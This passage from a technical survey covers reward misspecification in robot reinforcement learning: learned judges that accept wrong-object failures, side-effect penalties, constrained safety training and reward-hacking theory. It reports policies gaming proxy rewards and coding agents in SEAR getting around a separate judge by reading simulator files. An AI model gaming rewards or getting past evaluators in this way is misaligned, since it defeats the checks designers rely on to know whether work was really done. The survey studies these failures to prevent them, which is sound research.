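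Models did well when success could be judged by which object had moved, but were close to chance when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks. The best models on FailBench are large general ones. On the source most relevant here, which contains edited episodes in which the arm acts on the wrong object or leaves an object in the wrong place, RoboReward-8B scored 0.52, compared with 0.79 for Gemini 3 Flash. This difference between models may explain the errors in the drawer experiments, even though an open drawer is easy to see.

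Navasardyan and colleagues also found that models tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous, and that more reasoning didn't correct this. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best model alone in the same comparison. Cropping the video to the region that determines the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 points.

Even a much better judge could cause the drawer problem. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5% of episodes, acts on the wrong object in 15% and fails in other ways in 80%. A judge accepts 90% of the successes, 30% of the wrong-object failures and 2% of the other failures. Its balanced accuracy is about 0.92, far above anything on FailBench. If the next policy simply imitates the accepted episodes, the shares become:

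| Outcome | Share of all episodes | Acceptance rate | Share of accepted episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 5% | 90% | 42% |
| Wrong-object failure | 15% | 30% | 42% |
| Other failure | 80% | 2% | 15% |

In this example, which uses invented figures, the share of successes would increase eightfold and the share of wrong-object failures would nearly triple. The judge rejects 70% of wrong-object failures but almost all fumbled attempts, so wrong-object failures make up a larger share of the attempts that remain.

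### Misleading and uninformative rewards

A reward model can also fail so badly that the policy never learns the task. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a vision-language model's success labels as the reward. The model often labeled the attempt a success as soon as the arm picked up the nut. Over five runs, the policy earned more and more reward but never completed the task.

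Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction before training. A second model proposes new wordings, and the system tests each one on every partial clip of 3 to 10 demonstrations. It weights rejecting unfinished clips 100 times as heavily as recognizing finished ones, because false acceptances do the most harm. This improved learning across their tasks. However, the partial clips all come from competent attempts on the right object, so a wording could pass the test perfectly and still accept the wrong object.

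Other rewards give the policy too little to learn from. *RMTL* (2026) uses the similarity between camera images and a sentence describing the goal as the reward. With a single sentence, the reward hardly changed for most of the episode because the gripper was mostly far from anything the sentence described. Separate sentences for approaching, aligning and grasping gave a reward that rose within each stage, although the agent also needed to start its practice near the goal. *SARM2* (2026) found that Robometer's progress estimate came close to 1 early in the episode, which leaves little reward to gain from finishing. *RARM* (2026) found that failed attempts at folding a cloth collected 88% as much total reward from Robometer as successful ones, compared with 50% under RARM's own method.

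Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *SOLE-R1*. A robot had to learn each of 40 tasks starting from random movement, with no reward except a model's progress estimates. It learned 24 tasks with their model, which describes what has changed at each step before it gives an estimate. It learned fewer than ten with any of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Robometer or RoboReward. They report that policies trained on the strongest general models quickly found behaviour that the model rated as successful but that did not complete the task.

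Part of the improvement seems to come from training the model on bad attempts. Schroeder and colleagues inserted random movements into simulated demonstrations and played parts of real videos backwards, so that the model learned to lower its estimate when the robot undid its progress. Neither change produces examples of a robot skilfully moving the wrong object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples, in which the robot performs the same action on a different object in the scene.

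### When the agent builds its own judge

Coding agents can now write a robot's control program, test it and revise it, and some also write the code that decides whether a test succeeded. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such agents on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. Li and colleagues point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that a model that writes both a task and its success check can misread the task the same way in both. Such a mistake can also affect later tasks, because SEAR's agents save skills and notes for reuse, and Wang and colleagues found that the agents carried over wrong beliefs as well as useful skills.

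SEAR uses a separate judge for its reported results, which the agent can't inspect. When time runs out, the system freezes the agent's program and runs it from new starting positions, and the judge ignores any success the program reports. Some agents still got around the separation, for example by reading object shapes from the simulator's files. On the physical robot, an external evaluator compares images from before and after each attempt, and a human operator confirms its verdict in the final tests.

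## Side behaviours the reward ignores, pays for or punishes

A robot can act on the right object and still do things the task doesn't require, such as bumping a shelf, reopening a drawer or looking inside the wrong cupboard. These side behaviours can raise, lower or not affect the training reward, and the effect is often only weakly related to the harm they cause.

Knocking things over usually has no effect on the reward. The project page of *SafeVLA*, a method for training household robots to avoid damage, describes a simulated robot that had to find a hard drive and pick it up. On the way, the robot knocked over a mailbox balanced precariously on a rack, then dragged it along. If the reward depends only on picking up the hard drive, hitting and dragging the mailbox doesn't change it.

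Other side behaviours earn reward that the designer did not intend. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles. The same mistake is easy to make with a drawer. Suppose a robot has to open a drawer by 20 cm and put a bowl in it. It gets 0.1 for each centimetre the drawer opens and 10 for placing the bowl, which ends the episode. Doing the task earns 12, but opening and closing the drawer twenty times earns 40. Deducting 0.1 for each centimetre the drawer closes, as potential-based shaping would (ignoring discounting), cancels the reward from repeated opening.

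Harmless behaviour can also lose reward. Suppose a mug is in one of six closed cupboards, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for finding it and a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong door it opens. On average, the robot then gets more reward by not looking. A penalty for touching distractors can discourage searching among them in the same way. SIMA's judges failed some experienced human players for opening an unneeded menu, and Luo and colleagues' robot lost nearly all its reward under a rule that no unnamed object could move by more than 1 mm.

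### Safety conditions over a whole episode

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often robots cause problems that the success check doesn't detect. It keeps the tasks and success checks of LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 unchanged, records positions, contact forces and joint torques at every step, and tests the recordings afterwards.

They wrote the conditions in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a measured quantity behaves over time. The rule that bystander objects must stay within 5 mm of where they started is

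$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\left(\max_{i\in\mathcal{B}}\lVert x_i(t)-x_i(0)\rVert_2<5\text{ mm}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}$ means "at every moment from the start to time $T$", $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of bystander objects and $x_i(t)$ is the position of object $i$. The logic also gives a margin, which is the smallest value of 5 mm minus the displacement over the episode. If the robot nudges a vase by 3 mm, the margin is +2. If it shoves the vase 12 mm and then pushes it back, the margin is still −7, because the worst moment counts.

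A condition can also apply to only part of an episode. The rule for held objects is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\left(\text{carried}(t)\Rightarrow\theta(t)<15^\circ\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the tilt, so an object may tilt freely when the robot isn't carrying it. The other rules limit contact forces to 200 N, downward slipping in the grip to 2 cm and joint torque to 87 newton-metres, and forbid the arm from hitting itself.

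Some tasks require behaviour that these rules forbid. Sliding a wine bottle into a rack takes a tilt of about 60°, so every success would break the 15° rule. Fan and colleagues therefore give each task a set of tags that switch off the rules it conflicts with. A rule stays off for the whole episode, even during steps that don't conflict with it. When the task is to put a mug in a microwave and close the door, the displacement rule is off because the door has to move. The rule therefore would not apply if the robot knocked over a bystander object while carrying the mug.

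The tests covered 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, 24 different policies in all. Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, yet they broke a rule in 18% to 28% of all their episodes, including failed ones. The RoboCasa-365 policies broke a rule in 38% to 56% of their successful episodes. Among successful episodes only, the average was about 20% on LIBERO and 46% on RoboCasa-365.

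These rates depend heavily on the limits. Raising the force limit to 500 N lowers the RoboCasa-365 average from 46% to 26%, and reducing the limit to 100 N raises the average to 71%. Many of the force violations on LIBERO lasted a single step of 0.05 seconds. If a force has to stay above 200 N for two steps to count as a violation, the two ranges fall to 10–22% and 26–46%. Some violations are probably harmless, such as a bowl sliding 6 mm. On one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy broke a rule. That task may need hard contact, or the limit may be wrong for it.

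The policy with the highest success rate on RoboCasa-365 (81.9%) ranked sixth of nine for safety. On LIBERO, training with a reward made no obvious difference to how often policies followed the rules. The two policies trained this way followed them in 76.4% and 78.2% of episodes, compared with 71.8% to 82.0% for the 16 trained by imitation. The comparison isn't controlled, but there is little reason to expect a reward for success alone to make policies follow the rules more often.

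Fan and colleagues then used the rules for training. They ran π0.5 for 1,600 episodes on LIBERO's Spatial suite. It succeeded in 1,577 of them but broke a rule in 202 of those successes, almost always by moving a bystander object more than 5 mm. They matched safe and unsafe successes that had the same starting state, which produced 607 pairs, and used direct preference optimisation to train the policy to prefer the safe episode in each pair. A reward based only on success would have given both episodes the same reward.

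The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs (range 88.5% to 94.5%), while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Training the policy to imitate its own safe successes helped less, reaching 86% to 88%, though each variant had only one run. For one task, three of the starting states produced unsafe successes but no safe ones, so the policy had no pairs to learn from in those states.

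### Penalties that don't need a list

Someone has to write each of these rules, and no one will list every way to cause damage in a kitchen. Earlier researchers looked for a single penalty to cover side effects in general.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of side effects that the reward ignores. An agent on a grid has to reach a goal, with a box in the way. On the short route, it pushes the box where it can't be moved back. On a longer route, the push can be undone. The agent gets 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. A separate score, which the agent never sees, also subtracts 5 if the box ends up stuck against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. If the longer route takes two extra steps, the agent earns 2 more by trapping the box. Two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to get high visible rewards but did badly on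 the hidden scores of this test and three similar ones. Leike and colleagues had expected this, since neither algorithm has a way to work out what the reward leaves out.

A general penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $b_t$ and subtracts the difference:

$$r'_t=r_t-\beta\,d(s_t,b_t)$$

Here $\beta$ is a weight and $d$ is a measure of how much has changed. Measuring changes in position would treat moving a vase much like breaking it. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues instead measure which states the agent can no longer reach. If getting from state $x$ to state $y$ takes at least $N(x,y)$ steps, the reachability of $y$ from $x$ is $R(x,y)=\gamma^{N(x,y)}$, or 0 if the agent can't get there at all. The penalty averages the losses over all states $y$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$:

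$$d_{\text{RR}}(s,b)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}}\max\bigl(0,\;R(b,y)-R(s,y)\bigr)$$

The agent receives a small penalty for moving a vase, because it can put the vase back, and a larger one for breaking it, because it can then no longer reach any state with an intact vase.

Attainable utility, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures how much the agent's ability to achieve other goals has changed. With $n$ auxiliary goals, which can be random, and $V_i(s)$ as the return the agent could get from state $s$ by pursuing goal $i$, the measure is

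$$d_{\text{AU}}(s,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|V_i(b)-V_i(s)\bigr|$$

Both measures depend on the choice of baseline, and each choice can go wrong. Suppose a pan of soup is on a lit burner, and the soup will burn if nobody moves the pan. The robot's task is to take the pan off the burner, for which it gets a reward of 1.

The simplest baseline for measuring side effects is the starting state. If someone eats the soup, the robot can't bring it back, so its penalty rises even though it did nothing wrong. The robot could therefore earn more reward by keeping people away from the soup.

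Another baseline is the state the kitchen would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the soup anyway, so the robot isn't penalised for that. But if nobody comes, the soup would have burnt without the robot. If one auxiliary goal is to serve soup, its value is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the real kitchen, and attainable utility penalises the robot at every step for having saved the soup. Once it has collected its reward, the robot can remove the penalty by putting the pan back on the burner. Leike and colleagues had warned that this baseline could lead an agent to undo what it had just achieved, or to avoid the task altogether.

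Relative reachability reduces the problem because it counts only losses of reachability. The saved soup can still burn, but if that takes ten steps, the burnt state's reachability is $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$ instead of 1, so the robot still gains slightly by burning the soup.

A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The robot is penalised once for taking the pan off the burner. After that, doing nothing leaves the pan off, so the robot has no reason to undo its work. However, damage in progress also becomes part of the default. If the robot opens the fridge to put the soup away, doing nothing afterwards leaves the fridge open. Closing it would not cancel the earlier penalty, and might bring a new one for changing what was going to happen.

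SafeLife (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests side effects in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow, move and die by fixed rules. Agents trained only on the task reward did the tasks well but caused large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) added an attainable utility penalty based on a single random auxiliary goal. The agents still completed their tasks and avoided many of the side effects.

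SafeLife is still a two-dimensional grid. In a 3D kitchen, nobody could compute reachability between all pairs of states, and attainable utility needs a learned value function for each auxiliary goal. The 3D robot experiments described above used much simpler measures. The 5 mm rule uses a starting-state baseline and measures only the positions of bystander objects. It would count against the robot if someone else moved a vase, but Fan and colleagues' simulated scenes contain nobody else. Their training result suggests that even this crude measure can reduce side effects, at least on one suite of ten similar tasks. Luo and colleagues' 1 mm rule used the same baseline and failed because it was too strict. Neither experiment shows how reachability or attainable utility would work in 3D.

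### One weight or a limit

A designer who can measure unwanted behaviour can multiply that measure by a weight $\lambda$ and subtract it from the reward, but one weight rarely suits every task. Three invented tasks show why. Each gives a reward of 1 on success, uses a discount factor of 0.99, and subtracts $\lambda$ from the robot's return for each object it hits.

| Task | If the robot hits one object | If it hits nothing | Weight needed |
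|---|---|---|---|
| A cup stands beside the path | Succeeds in 40 steps, return 0.67 | Succeeds in 50 steps, return 0.61 | Above 0.064 |
| A vase stands in the doorway | Succeeds in 40 steps, return 0.67 | Succeeds in 200 steps by another door, return 0.13 | Above 0.535 |
| The target is on a crowded shelf | Average return 0.30, with one light bump per attempt | Does nothing, return 0 | Below 0.3 |

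No single weight works for all three tasks. A weight of 0.1 protects the cup but not the vase, while 0.6 protects both but stops the robot from attempting the crowded shelf.

The alternative is to limit the expected cost. The designer chooses a limit $b$, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return $J_r$ whose expected total cost $J_c$ stays within it. The usual method turns this into

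$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\bigl[-J_r(\pi)+\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-b)\bigr]$$

The weight $\lambda$ is still there, but training raises it while violations are above the limit and lowers it when they are below. The designer has to choose only the limit, which is easier to think about because it is a number of violations per episode.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated household robot this way on three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and fetching one from elsewhere in the house. The safety violations were collisions in tight corners, collisions with obstacles the robot had seen but was no longer looking at, damage to fragile items, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment. The limit for each task was 20% of the violations recorded with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for success. For finding objects, the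 limit was about 2.3 violations per episode.

| Method | Finding: success, cost | Picking up: success, cost | Fetching: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only (FLaRe) | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| Costs subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| Limit on expected cost (SafeVLA) | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Subtracting the costs from the reward made the robot safer but less successful at finding and fetching, and no safer at picking up. Limiting the costs instead led to lower costs and higher success on all three tasks. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed weights, and none that met the limit matched the success rate of the adjustable weight.

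The headline result is an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe. This matches the reduction in the sum of the three tasks' costs. Fetching makes up 69% of FLaRe's sum, so the figure mostly reflects that task. The average of the three tasks' reductions is 87%.

The two methods differed most in scenes where almost every attempt failed. The FLaRe policy averaged 71.68 violations per episode in these scenes, while the SafeVLA policy averaged 2.20 because it tended to stop after a cautious search.

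The training scenes mattered as much as the limit. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method to train in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, the cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell to 64.5%. A robot can't learn to avoid a precariously placed knife if it never encounters one in training. Changing the colours in the test scenes raised the cost on the fetching task well above its usual level, to 15.3, although costs on the other tasks stayed far below FLaRe's.

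The usefulness of a limit on expected cost also depends on how cost is counted. In *SafeVLA*, a hazard defined by a single moment adds 1 to the cost for every step it lasts, while a hazard defined by a sequence of events adds 1 in total. A robot that pushes against a wall in a corner for 50 steps could therefore incur 50 times the cost of one that knocks a knife off a counter.

An average can also hide where the damage happens. A limit of one violation per episode, averaged over ten tasks, allows ten violations per episode in one task if the others have none. Separate limits for each task prevent this, but a task can still meet its average limit despite a rare disaster. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training treats safety as a soft goal and doesn't guarantee that any particular movement is safe. Its method adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot is running.

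*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains for safety without continually trading reward against safety cost. It estimates from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe, then trains the policy for reward while the robot can and for recovery when the robot nears an unsafe state. Across five benchmarks, it reports 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA on average and a success rate 13 points higher. *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts future safety costs with a model that generates video of the results of the robot's actions, so the policy can learn from predicted damage before it happens.

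### Pushing instead of lifting

People disagree about whether some side behaviours are a problem. For example, the policy in *SimpleVLA-RL* learned to push a can to a pot instead of lifting it, and did the same in tasks that asked for one object to go to the left or right of another. The paper calls this "pushcut" and presents it as a more efficient solution than the one in the demonstrations.

There is a good case for accepting a push when a person wants the can beside the pot, because pushing gives the robot fewer chances to drop it. Some researchers look for such shortcuts on purpose. *SLAP* (2025) starts with a planner that clears obstacles by picking up and placing them one at a time, then uses reinforcement learning to find physical shortcuts that replace those steps.

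*Prism-GRPO* (2026), by contrast, treats a related shortcut as cheating. The instruction was to lift and place the can, but the policy sometimes left the can where it was and moved the pot towards it, which the paper calls a "shove-cheat". This happened in 5 of 25 trials with one training method, 1 of 25 with another and none of 25 with the paper's own. The difference between one and none could easily be chance.

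RoboTwin's demonstrations all show lifting, which suggests that lifting is acceptable but doesn't rule out other methods. The demonstrations come from scripted programs, and a programmer may have chosen lifting because it was easier to script. The wording of the instruction is a better guide to which methods are acceptable, as the table shows for three possible versions.

| Instruction | Lift the can to the pot | Push the can to the pot | Push the pot to the can |
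|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the can and the pot side by side" | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| "Move the can next to the pot" | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Not fulfilled |
| "Pick up the can and set it down next to the pot" | Fulfilled | Not fulfilled | Not fulfilled |

A success check that measures only the distance between the can and the pot would pass all nine combinations, three of them wrongly. It would also have to test that the pot did not move for the second instruction, and that the gripper held the can and the can left the table for the third.

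Even the third instruction may not cover what the person cares about. If the can is open and full, a robot could spill it as easily by lifting it as by pushing it. The person then wants the can to stay upright, so a limit on tilt during both pushing and carrying would help more than a rule about lifting.

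## What stronger optimisation does to an approximate reward

A misspecified reward can be harmless until training finds a policy that exploits the error, and stronger optimisation searches harder for such policies.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict test of whether a reward is safe to maximise. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward used in training. If $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are a policy's expected returns under the two, the pair is hackable when some policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

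$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

In words, the two rewards disagree about which of two policies is better. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a disagreement.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The designer values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable because it never reverses the designer's preference between two plans. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the designer prefers the two clean rooms.

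A proxy that gives 1 per room can also be safe or unsafe, depending on how much the rooms' true values differ. It is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, because cleaning any two is worth more than cleaning the third. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning it alone is worth more than cleaning the other two (2.5), but the proxy gives a higher score to cleaning the other two.

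Even the safe pairs stop being safe once the robot may act at random. Take the proxy that omits only the kitchen:

| Plan | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including stochastic ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or if both rank all policies identically. Potential-based shaping produces a reward that ranks policies the same way as the true reward, but it starts from the true reward, which the designer usually doesn't have.

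The reason is geometric. A policy's return can be written as

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is linear in these visit counts, so each reward defines a single uphill direction in the space of counts. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step goes uphill for one reward and downhill for the other. Random policies make every small step possible.

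Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task is hackable with respect to its designer's full preferences, however carefully it is written. A reward for opening a drawer, for example, ignores most of what its designer cares about.

### What restricting the policies changes

The theorem still applies to the kinds of policies that training is likely to produce, such as the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best return, or the set of all nearly deterministic ones. This is because each set contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

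With a finite set of policies, such as the cleaning robot's eight plans, for every reward there is at least one other non-trivial reward that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable with respect to it. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.) The proof shows only that such a reward exists, so the designer's own proxy may not be one.

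Neither result clearly applies to a robot's policy network. The network's weights can vary continuously, so its policies don't form a small finite set. But a camera can produce far more images than the network has weights, so the network can represent only a small part of the space of all possible policies. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite sets that don't have room in every direction, and only one of them allows an interesting unhackable pair.

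The definition is also strict, because a single reversed pair of policies makes the rewards hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find either policy. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, although the definition would count a policy that did. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee against hacking, but it doesn't show how often hacking will happen or how bad it will be.

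*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does put a size on the reversals, for errors in a simulator instead of errors in a reward. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real probabilities of the next state, for any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, no two policies can be reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both worlds if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\le\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

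At a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and ruling out reversals of more than 10 requires $\delta$ to be at most about 0.001. A deterministic simulator that puts a cup 1 mm from where it would really land has a $\delta$ of 1, because the simulated and real outcomes don't overlap at all. The bound is therefore of little use for robot physics, even where the simulator is good enough in practice.

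### Larger networks and longer training

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured the results of stronger optimisation in four environments: a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a simulator of blood glucose in a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine misspecified rewards of three types for these environments.

| Type of error | Example from traffic | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
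|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Lane changes cost too little | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed replaces commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Speed counts only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

They varied the number of network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly at some network size, a drop they call a phase transition.

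In one of these cases, the policy controls a car joining a busy motorway and is rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merge, which slows the other cars a little, while larger networks stop the car on the slip road because this earns more reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars travel at 25 m/s and a merging car would slow everyone to 22 m/s. Merging gives an average of 22 m/s, but parking gives 20 × 25 / 21 ≈ 23.8 m/s. The passengers in the parked car never arrive, yet the car lowers the average by only about 1.2 m/s.

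The glucose case is less clear. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk further but used more insulin, so treatment cost more. Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment for a patient who wants the lowest expected cost, but a patient who cares mainly about health would call it an improvement.

Longer training could do the same damage as a larger network. In Riverraid, with too small a penalty for jerky movement, both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. Finer control over the car's acceleration also lowered the true reward in traffic. Better optimisation wasn't always harmful, though. When the Riverraid agent had to survive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and scored more points in the ordinary game too. (Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level.)

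The drops are worrying because a designer who tested only small networks would have seen nothing wrong. They occurred even when proxy and true returns were positively correlated. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one task (random guessing gives 0.5).

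None of these environments involved one policy learning many physical tasks. The closest later evidence comes from robots trained on learned rewards. Luo and colleagues found that successes and wrong-object failures rose together in a drawer task. They suggest that this result and the more familiar fall in true performance are two stages of one process. In their second drawer study, Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes across episodes from before and after training. Its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was .372, worse than chance, although it was still .813 for separating successes from all failures.

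Schroeder and colleagues saw mostly reward hacking when general models such as GPT-5 supplied the reward. With their own model, more failures had low predicted success, because the reward was too flat or noisy to learn from. Such a reward wastes training time, but the designer can see that the robot hasn't learned the task.

These experiments don't repeat Pan and colleagues' comparison of network sizes. Luo and colleagues' main experiments used one network size, 251.7 million parameters, on one task at a time, so it remains unclear whether larger networks or more tasks would produce sudden drops in robots too.

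### Low error and high regret

A learned reward usually comes with a measure of its error on held-out data. Luo and colleagues cite Fluri and colleagues (2025) for the warning that low prediction error need not mean low regret after optimisation. Regret is the true return the designer loses by training on the learned reward $\hat R$ instead of the true reward $R$:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi)=J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\hat\pi)$$

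Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under $R$ and $\hat\pi$ the best under $\hat R$.

Suppose a reward model should output 1 if a robot rang a bell and 0 otherwise. It is correct except when the gripper only hovers above the bell, where it outputs 1 instead of 0. If these episodes make up 1% of the test set, the average error is 0.01. But a policy that always hovers gets a perfect predicted score and never rings the bell, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

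Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ under $\hat R$, its regret can't exceed the reward model's average error on the episodes of $\pi^*$ plus its average error on the episodes of $\hat\pi$. The guarantee breaks down because the held-out data measure neither of these errors. If a policy produces some episodes up to $C$ times as often as they occur in the data, its average error can be up to $C$ times the measured one. In the bell example, $C$ is 100 and the measured error is 0.01, so the policy's average error can be as high as 1.

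A low error is therefore reassuring only if the data cover what the policy will do after training. It helps to collect new episodes as the policy changes, as long as someone labels them correctly.

### How far a policy may move

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this dependence on the data into their definition. Designers choose a proxy, they argue, because it tracks the true reward on the behaviour they have in mind. They represent that behaviour by a base policy $\pi_0$, such as a model of human driving. A proxy $\tilde R$ is $r$-correlated if, over the states and actions that $\pi_0$ visits,

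$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-m}{\sigma}\right]=r>0$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of those states and actions, and the $m$'s and $\sigma$'s are the means and standard deviations of the two rewards. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than $\pi_0$. Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition, this one ignores reversals among policies that are all better than the base policy.

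Their main theorem limits the damage. Let $g$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over $\pi_0$, in standard deviations. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma}\ge\frac1r\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's visits have moved from the base policy's:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right]$$

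The divergence between the new policy and the base policy is large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. If the proxy and true rewards have correlation $r$, true reward is certain to improve when the proxy gain, measured in standard deviations, exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the square root of this divergence. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, a gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees improvement.

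Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward with the given correlation and train the policy for the worst one. Their bound, in the same notation, is

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma}\ge r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

The drawer experiment illustrates both bounds if we treat each episode as one of three outcomes and assign each outcome its average Robometer score. Successes rose from 17.2% to 27.4% and wrong-object failures from 14.1% to 25.0%, which gives a divergence of 0.21 and a proxy gain of 0.45. The true reward depends on how bad the designer considers a wrong-drawer failure. The table gives changes in average true reward, multiplied by 100.

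| True reward | Correlation | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Liu and colleagues' bound | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success 1, any failure 0 | .70 | +6.8 | +10.2 | +10.2 |
| Success 1, wrong drawer −1, other failure 0 | .12 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

(The second bound is exact here only because there are just three outcomes.)

Under the first true reward, training on Robometer was safe, and the theorem could have guaranteed this. Under the second, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the small measured loss could be due to chance. The robot and the proxy are the same in both rows, so computing the correlation requires deciding how bad a wrong-object failure is.

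For training, Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a penalty. The policy maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The usual alternative penalises differences between the two policies' action probabilities in each state. This penalty can be small even when the policies end up in very different states. A policy that departs from the trusted one in 1% of its steps will depart at least once in 95% of 300-step episodes, and one departure may be enough to put the gripper at the wrong drawer.

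They tested both penalties in several environments, including three of Pan and colleagues'. The table gives median true reward, with the traffic and glucose values in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
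| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The second penalty prevented the collapse in all three environments and nearly matched training on the true reward in two of them. These results use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a designer couldn't measure in practice, though Laidlaw and colleagues found that this penalty works over a wider range of weights than the first.

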